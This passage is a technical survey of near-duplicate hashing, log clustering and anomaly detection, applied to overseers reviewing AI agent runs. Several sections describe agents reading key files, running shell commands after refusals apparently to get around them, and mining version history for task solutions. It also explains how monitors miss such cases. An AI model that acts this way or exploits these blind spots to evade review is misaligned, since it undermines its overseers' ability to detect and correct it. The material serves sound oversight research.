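The estimate is the share of positions at which two signatures agree. Lines A and B, for example, contain nine different word pairs between them, and each pair is equally likely to receive the smallest number. If `read file` receives it, both lines have the same minimum, because both contain that pair. If any of the other eight receives it, the minimums differ, because only one line contains that pair. The chance of agreement is therefore 1/9, which is the Jaccard similarity, and the same argument holds for any two sets. Broder's version uses one function and keeps several of the smallest numbers, but works on the same principle.

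If the true similarity is s, each position agrees with probability s. The number of agreements then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin, and the estimate has a standard error of

√(s(1 − s) / k)

The error is largest at s = 0.5, where it is 0.07 for 50 hashes, 0.05 for 100 and 0.035 for 200. With 100 hashes, the estimate for two texts with a true similarity of 0.5 would usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Broder considers 100 values reasonable for practical use and 200 more than enough.

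He and his collaborators tried the method on more than 30 million web pages, with a similarity threshold of 50%. They found 3.6 million clusters containing 12.3 million pages. In 2.1 million of the clusters, all the pages were identical, so exact fingerprints alone would have found them. The other 1.5 million clusters included pages that were similar but not identical.

### SimHash

SimHash reduces a text to a single string of bits, and similar texts get strings that differ in only a few places. It comes from Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, who starts from a text as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each possible word. The entry can be the number of times the word occurs. A random plane through the origin divides the space of vectors in two, and one bit records which side the text's vector is on. For two vectors with an angle θ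 between them, in radians,

P(same bit) = 1 − θ/π

Texts with identical vectors always get the same bit, while texts with no words in common have vectors at a right angle and agree on about half of their bits by chance. The number of differing bits, known as the Hamming distance, therefore estimates the angle between two vectors.

*Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) describes how to calculate a 64-bit version. The software hashes each word to 64 bits and keeps a running total for each bit position. For each word, it adds the word's weight to a total if the corresponding bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0. After the last word, positive totals become 1 and the others become 0. The weights let distinctive words count for more than common ones.

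Manku and colleagues at Google tested this on 8 billion web pages. They sampled pairs of pages whose fingerprints differed by one to ten bits and judged by hand whether the pages were near-duplicates, meaning they differed only in details such as advertisements or timestamps. With the recommended limit of three differing bits, precision and recall were both close to 0.75, so about a quarter of the reported pairs were wrong. A lower limit missed more near-duplicates, and a higher one matched more pages that were different.

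Trying every 64-bit string within three bits of a given one would take more than 41,000 lookups. Manku and colleagues avoid this by splitting each fingerprint into blocks, for example four blocks of 16 bits. If two fingerprints differ in at most three bits, at least one of the four blocks must be identical in both. The software can look up each block in its own sorted table and check only the fingerprints it finds there. With four tables, each lookup returns about 260,000 candidates on average. With 20 tables and smaller blocks, it returns at most eight, but the tables take up five times as much space before compression.

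Henzinger compared SimHash with a MinHash-based method on 1.6 billion web pages. Both used the same storage per page and found about the same number of correct pairs, but precision was about 0.5 for SimHash and 0.38 for the MinHash method. SimHash ignored the order of words, while the MinHash method ignored how often a series of words occurred. Both did well on pairs of pages from different websites and badly on pairs from the same site.

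Pages from one site often share menus and other standard text, which probably explains much of this difference. Log lines from one program also share standard text, so precision on logs could be closer to the poor results within sites than to the good results across sites, unless the software removes the shared text first.

### How locality-sensitive hashing limits the number of comparisons

Signatures reduce the work in each comparison but not the number of pairs to compare. A collection of 100,000 different texts has about 5 billion pairs. *Finding Similar Items* (2011), a textbook chapter, gives the number of pairs as the reason for using locality-sensitive hashing, which selects only the pairs most likely to be similar.

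With MinHash, the software cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers. It then compares two texts only if they agree on all r numbers in at least one band. For texts with Jaccard similarity s, the chance of this follows in four steps:

1. One number agrees with probability s.
2. All r numbers in a band agree with probability s^r.
3. No band agrees completely with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

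A signature of 100 numbers can form 20 bands of five. Texts with a similarity of 0.8 then have a 0.9996 chance of being candidates for comparison. At 0.4 the chance is 0.186, and at 0.2 it is 0.006. Other ways of dividing the same 100 numbers give very different results:

| Similarity | 50 bands of 2 | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | almost 1 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.9998 | 0.186 | 0.001 |
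| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.006 | 0.000001 |

With 20 bands of five, the method misses about four in 10,000 pairs with a similarity of 0.8, one in five at 0.6, and more than half at 0.5. The software normally checks the candidate pairs afterwards and discards false matches, but this check can't recover a pair that never became a candidate. Leskovec (2024) describes these missed pairs as the method's drawback in his course slides.

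A missed pair matters more when the collection contains few similar messages. In a group of a thousand similar messages, one that fails to match another will probably still match a third. If an unusual event has happened only twice, a miss leaves a reviewer with two apparently unrelated cases.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the dissimilar pairs, because there are so many of them. If nearly all of the 5 billion pairs have a similarity of 0.2, about 32 million become candidates, which avoids more than 99% of the comparisons. If the texts share standard wording and most pairs have a similarity of 0.4, there are about 930 million candidates. Ten bands of ten would reduce that to about 5 million, but would miss almost a third of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8.

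Charikar shows that hashing of this kind can't work for the overlap coefficient, which is the fraction of the smaller set's elements that are also in the larger set. For example, {a} and {b} each have an overlap of 1 with {a, b}, so all three sets would always have to get the same hash. But {a} and {b} have an overlap of 0 with each other, so they should never get the same hash. A search for short passages inside long transcripts therefore needs a different method.

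### Why short lines are harder than long documents

The web pages in Broder's test typically had about 1,000 n-grams each. If each n-gram is seven words long, changing one word in the middle of a page affects seven of them and reduces the similarity only to 0.99. Line A has six words, which make five word pairs. Changing one of its middle words affects two of those pairs and reduces the similarity to 0.43. With 20 bands of five, the software would then compare the original and changed lines only about a quarter of the time.

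SimHash has the same problem. By the angle formula, replacing one of six different words changes about 12 of the hash's 64 bits on average, while replacing one of 1,000 changes about one. Lines A and B differ in two words, so their hashes would differ in about 17 bits. The three-bit limit that works fairly well for web pages would separate almost all such lines, even when they come from the same logging statement. Manku and colleagues suggest that small documents may need a different technique from large ones.

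Short lines also limit how finely the similarity threshold can be adjusted. Two lines with five distinct word pairs each can only have a similarity of 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1, so thresholds of 0.45 and 0.65 have the same effect. A MinHash signature of one hundred 32-bit numbers takes up 400 bytes, far more than line A with its 40 characters. For single lines, MinHash is worthwhile only for reducing the number of comparisons.

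An agent's transcript also contains long texts, such as web pages and documents that its tools return. The methods should work better on these, but they still find only copies and near-copies. Two refusals in different words can have a Jaccard similarity of 0. Very common texts can also cause unrelated records to be grouped together. Manku and colleagues found unusually large groups of identical fingerprints from empty pages and "File not Found" messages. Empty tool replies and standard error messages would produce similar groups in agent records, whatever the agent was trying to do.

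### Results on logs

Tools that apply MinHash to logs adapt it to short lines. *Delog* masks the lines first and uses single words as its n-grams. It then uses longest common subsequence, as Spell does, to check the lines that MinHash grouped.

*LogLSHD* (Huang, Wu and Li, 2025) goes further and removes every word that contains anything other than letters, apart from a full stop or comma at the end. Lines A, B and C become `read file ok bytes`, and D becomes `run shell cat exit`. Before hashing, the parser groups lines that have the same number of words, the same length and the same characters at certain positions. It takes one line from each group, calculates a signature of 50 numbers for it, and compares lines whose signatures share a band. Lines above a similarity threshold form a cluster, and the parser derives a template from ten of them.

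On the large logs of Loghub-2.0, Huang and colleagues report that their parser took 73% less time than Drain on average and had 15% higher parsing accuracy. It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to MinHash, because the simple rules at the start have already grouped many of the lines. They also note that exact matching may work better on some logs, because removing words with digits and symbols leaves little except fixed wording. In that case the parser doesn't use MinHash.

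Larger records provide more text to compare. In *Clustering server properties and syntactic structures in state machines*, Jatko (2021) tested ways of grouping server error reports at Facebook, including by Jaccard similarity. Engineers had been grouping these reports by hand. Each report combined facts about the server, such as its model and software versions, with a history of the states it had been in. The thesis reports good results overall, but it ignores clusters of fewer than 50 reports because the aim was to find widespread faults. Someone looking for a single dangerous run could not ignore small clusters. Jatko also warns that engineers can reach different diagnoses from reports with identical information, because they interpret the same errors differently.

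## Clustering whole runs

A reviewer of AI agents usually has to judge whole runs. Grouping single log lines can show that refusals are common, but not which runs failed for the same reason. To compare runs, software needs a short description of each one. For ordinary programs, this is often a count of the events in the run. Researchers often use embeddings for agents, which also work on text that doesn't follow a template.

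### Runs as event counts

Once a parser has given every line a template, each template can serve as a type of event. A run then becomes a vector that counts how many times each template occurs in it. If the five example lines make up one run, its vector is (3, 1, 1), with the templates in the order successful read, shell command, refused read.

Software often compares such vectors by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them:

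distance(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

For event counts, the distance is 1 if two runs have no events in common and 0 if they contain the same events in the same proportions, as with the vectors (3, 1, 1) and (30, 10, 10). This is useful if runs of the same kind vary in length, but it hides the difference between an agent that met one refusal and an agent that met ten.

Raw counts also let routine events dominate the distance between runs. A second run with the same events but no refusal has the vector (3, 1, 0), and its distance from the first is only 0.05. If both runs had 30 successful reads, the distance would be less than 0.001. Yet the refusal may be the only event worth reviewing. Many methods therefore give rare events more weight.

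### How LogCluster weights events

*Log Clustering based Problem Identification for Online Service Systems* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presents LogCluster, a method developed with Microsoft's service teams to help engineers find out why an online service failed. The formulas below follow *On the Use of Automated Log Clustering to Support Effort Reduction* (Rosenberg and Moonen, 2018), which describes the method and tests it on other data.

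One part of the weight depends on how rare an event is. If N is the number of runs and n the number of runs that contain event e, then

w_f(e) = S(log(N / n)), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With natural logarithms, this simplifies to N / (N + n). An event that occurs in every run has a weight of 0.5, and one that occurs in only one of 100 runs has a weight of 0.99. Rarity alone can therefore at most double an event's weight.

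The other part compares production, where customers use the service, with earlier tests in a laboratory. The contrast weight w_con(e) is 1 if the event occurs only in production, and 0 otherwise. LogCluster averages the two parts:

w(e) = 0.5 × w_con(e) + 0.5 × w_f(e)

An event that never occurred in the laboratory has a weight of at least 0.75, while every other event has a weight below 0.5. Suppose there are 100 runs, and refusals occurred only in production:

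| Event | Runs that contain it | w_f | w_con | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful read | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shell command | 50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Refused read | 5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.98 |

According to Rosenberg and Moonen, LogCluster's weighting depends only on whether an event occurs in a run, not how often. The run with the refusal becomes (0.25, 0.33, 0.98) and the run without it (0.25, 0.33, 0). The distance between them rises from 0.05 to 0.61.

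The result depends heavily on the laboratory runs. If refusals had also occurred there, their weight would be 0.48 and the distance would be 0.34. Likewise, an AI agent's bad habit would get no extra weight later if it had already appeared in the test runs.

### Merging runs into clusters

LogCluster groups the weighted vectors by hierarchical clustering. It starts with each run in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the closest two are more than 0.5 apart. In the example, the two runs are 0.61 apart, so they stay separate, but they would merge at 0.34.

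Measuring the distance between clusters of several runs requires another rule, called the linkage. LogCluster uses complete linkage, which takes the distance between the two least similar runs, one from each cluster. Single linkage uses the two most similar runs. Suppose run 1 is 0.3 from run 2, run 2 is 0.4 from run 3, and run 1 is 0.8 from run 3, and that clusters merge only if they are less than 0.5 apart. Both rules merge runs 1 and 2. Single linkage then adds run 3 because it is 0.4 from run 2, but complete linkage does not, because run 3 is 0.8 from run 1. Single linkage can therefore build long chains of runs whose ends have little in common.

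LogCluster represents each cluster by the run with the smallest average distance to the others. It also keeps a knowledge base of earlier sequences, so engineers only have to read new representatives. Lin and colleagues tested it on two Hadoop-based applications and two large Microsoft services, and report that it outperformed an earlier method that grouped only runs with identical event sequences.

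A representative is the most typical run in its cluster. If ten runs fail because of a missing file, and in one of them the agent also opens a file of passwords, LogCluster may put all ten in the same cluster, and the run that opened the passwords would be the least likely to be chosen as the representative.

### Homogeneity, completeness and effort reduction

Engineers who want to test such a method need a set of runs whose causes of failure they already know. Two measures then compare the clusters with those causes. Homogeneity is high if each cluster contains runs with only one cause, so merge errors lower it. Completeness is high if all runs with the same cause are in one cluster, so split errors lower it. Both range from 0 to 1:

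homogeneity = 1 − H(cause | cluster) / H(cause)

completeness = 1 − H(cluster | cause) / H(cluster)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Homogeneity is the share of the uncertainty about a run's cause that disappears once we know its cluster. Both measures matter because each can equal 1 for a clustering that wouldn't help a reviewer. Homogeneity is 1 when every run has its own cluster, and completeness is 1 when all runs are in one cluster.

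Homogeneity can be much lower than the percentage of runs that share their cluster's majority cause, though the two are easily confused. Suppose 100 runs have two causes, with 50 runs each, and a method makes two clusters, each with 45 runs from one cause and 5 from the other. Ninety per cent of the runs share their cluster's majority cause, but the homogeneity is only 0.53.

Effort reduction measures how much less there is to read. If a reviewer reads one representative from each of r clusters instead of all n runs,

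effort reduction = 1 − r / n

With 100 failed runs in 10 clusters, the effort reduction is 1 − 10/100 = 0.90. Random clusters would give the same figure, so Rosenberg and Moonen multiply it by homogeneity. With a homogeneity of 0.8, the scaled effort reduction is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. The reviewer still reads only 10 runs, but the lower figure includes a penalty for the risk that those 10 don't represent the other 90.

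### The test on Cisco's logs

Rosenberg and Moonen tested LogCluster on logs from Cisco Norway, where software automatically builds and tests each new version of a videoconferencing system. They used 18 datasets, one per integration test, each with 8 to 342 failed runs and 297 to 4,277 successful ones. They gave the extra weight to events that occurred only in failed runs, instead of events that occurred only in production.

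The correct groups came from search patterns that Cisco engineers had already written for known faults. Rosenberg and Moonen kept only the failed runs that matched exactly one known fault, so the results don't show how well the method handles new faults or runs with several faults.

The study compared six variants, which combined two ways of weighting events with three ways of using the successful runs. The weighting was either LogCluster's own, labelled idf, or tf-idf, which also considers how often an event occurs within a run. The successful runs entered in one of these ways:

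- Proportional contrast, LogCluster's own method, gives extra weight to events that occur only in failed runs.
- Pre-filtering removes every event that also occurs in successful runs.
- Post-filtering calculates the weights from successful and failed runs together, then discards the successful ones before clustering.

The table gives the median of each measure over the 18 datasets. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures overall agreement with the correct groups. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random grouping.

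| Weighting | Use of successful runs | AMI | Homogeneity | Effort reduction | Scaled effort reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idf | proportional (LogCluster) | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| tf-idf | proportional | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| idf | pre-filtering | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| tf-idf | pre-filtering | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| idf | post-filtering | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
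| tf-idf | post-filtering | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

Because each column is a separate median, the last one isn't exactly the product of the two before it.

At the median, an engineer using LogCluster would have to read about 15 of every 100 failed runs. With proportional contrast and tf-idf, the engineer would have to read about 26, but homogeneity rises from 0.72 to 0.96. Someone looking for dangerous behaviour might well accept reading 11 more runs per 100 for far fewer merge errors. Post-filtering with idf saves the most reading but has the lowest homogeneity, so effort reduction is misleading on its own.

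Most of the differences in AMI could be due to chance. Only one of 15 comparisons between variants was statistically significant, and in that one LogCluster scored higher than post-filtering with idf. Rosenberg and Moonen conclude that the alternatives have no significant advantage over the original.

Results also varied widely between datasets. One had 41 failed runs with three causes, and LogCluster made the ideal number of clusters, three. But the homogeneity was 0.17, so the clusters had little to do with the causes. The method was perfect on the two smallest datasets, which had only one cause each.

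Rosenberg and Moonen's *Improving Problem Identification via Automated Log Clustering using Dimensionality Reduction*, a companion study on the same data, tried 357 combinations of distance threshold and contrast weight. Complete linkage worked best and single linkage worst. Results were adequate only when the threshold was between roughly 0.25 and 0.6, a range that includes LogCluster's 0.5. The study also used non-negative matrix factorisation to replace individual events with a few groups of events that tend to occur together before clustering. This raised median AMI over all settings from 0.34 to 0.46 and made the choice of threshold matter less.

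### What event counts leave out

Event counts inherit the parser's merge errors, so reading the key file still counts as an ordinary successful read. Counting also discards order. Three successful reads, one shell command and one refusal can occur in 20 different orders, all with the same count vector, (3, 1, 1). In some of these, the agent runs the shell command straight after the refusal, perhaps to get around it, while in others it ran the command long before.

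Counting pairs of successive events preserves some of their order. But a collection with 200 templates has 40,000 possible pairs, so nearly all entries in a run's vector would be zero. Sequence models capture more of the order by learning which events usually follow which.

Another option is to describe each run by a few chosen features. Two agents can have the same high error rate even if one recovers quickly from each error and the other goes from one error to the next, so *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) also measures how often agents recover and how long a series of errors lasts. It uses 16 such features to cluster 126 combinations of agent software and language model. However, it represents each combination by its median over hundreds of runs, so a single strange run would have almost no effect.

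*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) treats each run as a path through a set of states and measures, for example, how often the path returns to an earlier state. These measurements separated 1,666 failed runs, from a collection of runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, into two groups. The agent was stuck in a loop of edits in 44% of the failed runs and gave up early in the other 56%, usually still submitting an answer. The measurements also helped predict which runs would fail, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for run length alone. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

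### Clustering embeddings

An agent's own messages have no templates to count, but an embedding model can turn each message into a vector, often with thousands of numbers. Two refusals in different words may then have vectors that are close together, even though they share no n-grams.

A common way to cluster embeddings is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm works as follows:

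1. It picks k starting points as centres.
2. It assigns each text to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average of the texts assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

There are two common ways to choose k. The elbow method runs k-means with several values and measures how far the texts lie from their centres. This total falls as k grows, and the user picks the point after which it falls only slowly. The silhouette score instead compares a text's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

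silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. The user picks the k with the highest average. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) does this for harmful chatbot replies in simulated conversations, then runs k-means again inside each cluster to find subgroups. Both methods measure only how compact and separate the clusters are, not whether they correspond to different behaviour.

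*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) used k-means and the elbow method to group 98 answers from an agent that decides on access requests into clusters of 58, 37, 1, 1 and 1. The largest cluster contained decisions under one rule, and the second contained apologies and refusals. The study treated the three single answers as negligible, which is reasonable for improving the agent's usual performance, but a safety reviewer should probably read those three first.

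Density-based clustering doesn't require the user to choose the number of clusters. HDBSCAN, a widely used density-based algorithm, finds regions where many points lie close together and leaves isolated points without a cluster. The user instead sets a minimum cluster size, which can be just as hard to choose. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, used HDBSCAN to look for misbehaviour in three collections of agent actions. The best minimum size was 128 in one, 256 in another and 2 in the third, and they could determine these values only because they already knew which actions were misbehaviour.

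### Why software shortens or cuts transcripts first

A single embedding of a long transcript mixes everything that happened in it. If software averages the embeddings of 1,000 steps, the one step in which an agent read a key file contributes a thousandth of the result. The embedding can also reflect the subject of the task more strongly than the agent's behaviour, so two runs on the same code project look more similar than two runs that cheated in the same way.

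Hodoscope therefore splits each run into single actions. A language model summarises each action in about ten words and adds about ten more on its likely purpose. Hodoscope embeds these summaries, then suggests an order for reviewing the actions, starting with kinds that are unusually common in one group of runs.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much the summaries helped. In about 2% of the 4,006 actions in one collection, the agent looked through a project's version history, which contained the solutions to its tasks. With summaries, the first confirmed case was third in the suggested order on average. With embeddings of the raw text, it was 31st, slightly worse than the 29th place expected from a random order. In the other two collections, leaving out the summaries moved the first case from 1st to 3rd and from 4th to 8th.

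But these summaries leave out file paths, because Zhong and colleagues wanted the same action in different projects to produce nearly the same text. Lines A and C could both become "read a file", which would hide the key file just as masking does. Hodoscope keeps the original action available, but a reviewer has to open it to see the path. Zhong and colleagues also warn that misbehaviour in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster.

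*TraceDance* (2026) shortens its material much further, reducing each of 20,000 agent sessions to one phrase for the subject area and one for the type of task. This follows the approach of Clio, a system for summarising large numbers of conversations. The resulting clusters show what people use agents for. In long sessions, the agent's software may replace older messages with a summary to save space. *TraceDance* uses only the text before the first such replacement, so the agent's behaviour after that point cannot affect the clusters.

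Dividing a run into steps can also preserve order. *Divergent Paths* (2026) embeds every step from up to 50 runs of the same task and clusters the steps into states. Each run then becomes a sequence of states that software can compare with the others. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) uses a language model to group steps that have the same meaning but different wording, separately for each agent in a team. This turns free text back into a limited set of events that software can count much like templates.

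### Grouping failures by their cause

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) clustered 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of language model and agent software. For each failure, a language model explained what went wrong, under what condition, and what the agent should have done. *ProbeAgent* embedded these explanations instead of the transcripts. It linked very similar pairs automatically and asked a language model about many of the uncertain ones.

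On a subset of 961 failures, links between pairs alone produced 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures. This is the same chain effect that makes single linkage unreliable. The team therefore added a requirement that the average similarity among a group's members exceed, by a set margin, the highest similarity between any member and any outsider. This produced 505 groups. The team also set some failures aside, assigned them to groups afterwards, and had a language model review the matches. It agreed with 91.8% of them, up from 78.0% without the added requirement.

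Two people reviewed a sample of 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned group descriptions and correctly rejected 83% of similar descriptions from other groups. The groups were much more specific than ordinary categories. The method spread the 264 failures in the category "incomplete work" over 163 groups. One group contained failures in which agents planned a necessary action but never carried it out.

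Grouping failures this precisely leaves more of them to read. All 1,244 failures fell into 565 groups, an effort reduction of 0.55, compared with LogCluster's median of 0.85 on the Cisco logs. Only 27 groups contained failures from more than one combination of model and software.

The groups also depend on the language model's explanations. Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations by building new tasks with the same supposed trigger and running the same agent on them. In 48 cases, the error did not recur in any new task. Some of those errors may have been specific to the original task, and some of the explanations may have been wrong about the cause.

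## Finding unusual lines and runs

Clustering can still leave a reviewer with hundreds of groups to choose from. Anomaly detectors help by modelling what is usual and flagging the lines or runs that depart from it. Each kind of detector uses a different definition of normal, which determines what it misses.

### New and rare templates

The simplest detector keeps a list of the templates it has seen and flags any line that matches none of them. This can reveal unexpected faults, but it also flags harmless new messages added by software updates. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) cites a study of Microsoft's online services in which 30.3% of logs had changed in the latest version.

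Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, measured this kind of change in BGL, a log from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer. The first 70% of the log had 1,524 templates, and the remaining 30% added 1,222 more. When they divided the log into windows of 100 lines, 55.5% of the windows with an anomaly in the later part contained at least one new template. A detector that flagged only new templates would have missed the other 44.5%.

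Another simple rule flags templates that occur fewer than a set number of times, so anything frequent counts as normal. On the five example lines, this rule missed the key file in line C. Both rules also check each line separately, so they can't detect when familiar lines occur unusually often or in an unusual order.

### Changed counts

The counts of many events in a program rise and fall together. For example, a program normally closes every file it opens. Xu and colleagues (2009), whose HDFS log later became a standard test, used such relations to find unusual runs. They represented each run as a vector of event counts and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which these vectors vary most. These directions form the normal space. As *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (2021) explains, the method flags a run if its count vector lies far from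 that space.

Suppose three normal runs have the counts (2, 2), (5, 5) and (9, 9) for files opened and files closed. All three points lie on one line, which is the normal space here. The distance of any other run from it is

distance = |opened − closed| / √2

A run that opens six files and closes two is 2.83 from the line. A run that opens and closes 200 files has a distance of 0, although no earlier run was nearly as long. In this example, PCA treats the usual proportions as normal, so it would not flag an agent that read far more files than its task required. In real logs, normal runs scatter around the normal space, so the threshold has to allow for some distance.

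Counts can also show which machine is unusual. *Understandable Log-Based Anomaly Localisation through Inter-Host Distances* (Ali, 2024) adapts Burrows's Delta, a statistic that scholars use to identify a text's author from its word frequencies. The adapted statistic measures how much one machine's logs differ from those of the others, which points analysts to particular machines and periods. If the same fault affected every machine, none of them would stand out.

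### Unseen short sequences

Counts ignore order, but a detector can also learn which short sequences of events normally occur. Forrest and colleagues (1996) did this for system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They recorded the short-range patterns of calls in normal operation and counted departures from them in later runs.

In the following example, R is a successful read, S a shell command and F a refused read. The detector learns from runs 1 and 2 by storing every series of three consecutive events. It then checks runs 3 and 4:

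| Run | Events | Three-event windows | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | R S R R F | RSR, SRR, RRF | – |
| 2 (training) | R R S R F | RRS, RSR, SRF | – |
| 3 | R R F S R | RRF, **RFS**, **FSR** | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | R R R S F | **RRR**, **RRS** is known, **RSF** | 2 of 3 |

All four runs have the same event counts, and only the windows show that the agent in run 3 used the shell right after a refusal. But run 4 has the same score as run 3, even though it differs from run 2 only in that one read came before the shell command instead of after it.

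More training data would reduce such false alarms only slowly, because 200 templates allow 8 million possible three-event windows and most logs contain a small fraction of them. Shorter windows produce fewer false alarms but miss more anomalies. A three-event window also can't connect a refusal with a shell command ten steps later.

### Predicting the next event

DeepLog, which Du and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the stored windows with a neural network. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a series of events one by one and keeps a summary of what came before. DeepLog trains it on normal runs and then works as follows:

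1. It gives the network the most recent events, typically ten.
2. The network assigns a probability to each template as the next event.
3. If the actual next event isn't among the most likely candidates, usually the top nine, DeepLog flags it.

*ClusterLog* (2023) uses the same kind of rule with windows of ten events. Such a detector treats any reasonably likely continuation as normal, even if that exact sequence did not appear in its training logs.

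If one flagged event is enough to flag a run, false alarms become more likely as runs get longer. Suppose the actual next event is among the top candidates 99.9% of the time in normal runs, and that errors are independent. The chance of a false alarm is then 2% for a normal run of 20 events and 63% for one of 1,000 events, a length that an AI agent's run can easily reach.

DeepLog also checks parameters. For each template, a second network predicts the next values from earlier ones, and DeepLog flags a line if the prediction error is much larger than usual. This works well for quantities. If an agent's reads normally return about 1,000 bytes, a read of 5 billion bytes would stand out. But the key file in line C is only 411 bytes, so its size would probably look normal. The line is suspicious because of the path, which isn't a quantity.

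### How test design changes the scores

DeepLog reported an F1 of 0.96 on the HDFS log, and later detectors scored similarly. To test whether such results hold under different conditions, Le and Zhang compared five detectors on HDFS and on the logs of three supercomputers, BGL, Spirit and Thunderbird. DeepLog and LogAnomaly predict the next event and learn only from normal runs. PLELog learns from normal and unlabelled runs. LogRobust and a convolutional network (CNN) need examples of anomalies as well as normal runs.

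In one experiment they divided the supercomputer logs into one-hour windows and trained on 80% of them, either a random selection or the earliest 80%. A random selection lets a detector learn from events that happened after the ones it is tested on, which is impossible in real use. The table shows the results for BGL. The last column gives specificity for the split by time, which is the share of normal windows that the detector correctly does not flag.

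| Detector | F1, random split | F1, split by time | Specificity, split by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| PLELog | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| LogRobust | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| CNN | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

DeepLog flagged more than half of the normal windows, partly because it treats every new template as an anomaly. LogRobust and the CNN performed much better, but they need labelled anomalies, which an overseer of a new agent would rarely have.

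A detector can also have a high F1 and a high rate of false alarms. On Spirit with a random split, DeepLog had an F1 of 0.93 but a specificity of only 0.39. These figures imply that about four in five test windows were anomalous, so flagging every window would have given an F1 of about 0.89. Le and Zhang therefore recommend reporting specificity as well.

The way lines are grouped also affects detection scores. DeepLog's F1 on BGL was 0.23 with windows of 20 lines, 0.43 with one-hour windows and 0.998 when lines were grouped by machine node. However, the test with grouping by node used a random split, and 45% of its groups were anomalous, so the grouping may explain only part of the improvement.

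Le and Zhang also measured how soon each detector raised an alarm. With windows of 100 lines, DeepLog needed 14.3 lines on average, the fewest of the five. But it also flagged almost half of the normal windows on BGL at that window size, and a detector that raises so many alarms will often raise one early by chance.

### Whether the datasets are too easy

Landauer and colleagues examined six public logs, including HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird, in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2023). They conclude that most anomalies have little to do with the order of events and that simple techniques are enough to detect a high share of them. High scores on these logs are therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned anything about sequences.

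A test in *KRONE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. It flagged every run whose exact sequence of events didn't occur in the training data, which found 99.98% of the anomalies in HDFS and all of those in BGL and Thunderbird. But it also raised many false alarms, with a precision of 0.56 on HDFS, 0.36 on BGL and 0.12 on Thunderbird, so high recall alone is weak evidence that a detector works well on these logs.

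When a log contains many repeated runs, splitting it randomly makes the test especially easy. Xiao and colleagues found that the 575,061 runs in HDFS have only 589 different count vectors. After a random split, 99.95% of the test runs had the same count vector as some training run, so a detector could do well mostly by memorising the training vectors. They therefore repeated the test, keeping all runs with the same count vector on the same side of the split. For BGL, which has reliable timestamps, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest.

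The table gives average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal runs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of runs that are anomalies. XGBoost combines many decision trees.

| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, no shared counts | BGL, random | BGL, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts, logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
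| Event counts, XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Event order, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Template wording, XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

The random split made the detectors look almost equally good. With the stricter split, the simplest detector did best on HDFS, while the one that uses template wording did best on BGL. Wording probably helped on BGL because many new templates contained familiar words, although 418 of the 1,222 contained none.

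The stricter HDFS test is harder than normal use, since real systems repeat themselves. Its results also varied a lot with the choice of groups. For the LSTM, the standard deviation over five attempts was 0.21, so small differences in that column mean little. The test is still relevant for an overseer, because the training runs don't contain new kinds of misbehaviour.

Detectors also transferred poorly between systems. When Xiao and colleagues trained one on HDFS and applied it to BGL, where about 10% of windows are anomalous, its average precision was 0.19. This rose to 0.33 when they also used BGL's templates, without labels, to prepare the detector's text representation. A detector trained on one agent's logs may need similar preparation before it works on an agent with different tools.

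### How parsing errors affect detection

Most of these detectors work on templates, so they depend on the parser. Split errors create extra templates, which can cause false alarms. If a parser leaves file names in its templates, every new data file looks like a new kind of event.

Merge errors can hide anomalies. Suppose the parser puts refused reads in the same template as successful ones, as Drain does with the five example lines at a threshold of 0.3. Every F in the earlier sequences then becomes an R, so run 3 changes from R R F S R to R R R S R. Its windows are now RRR, RRS and RSR, which all occur in the changed training runs too, so the detector no longer flags anything.

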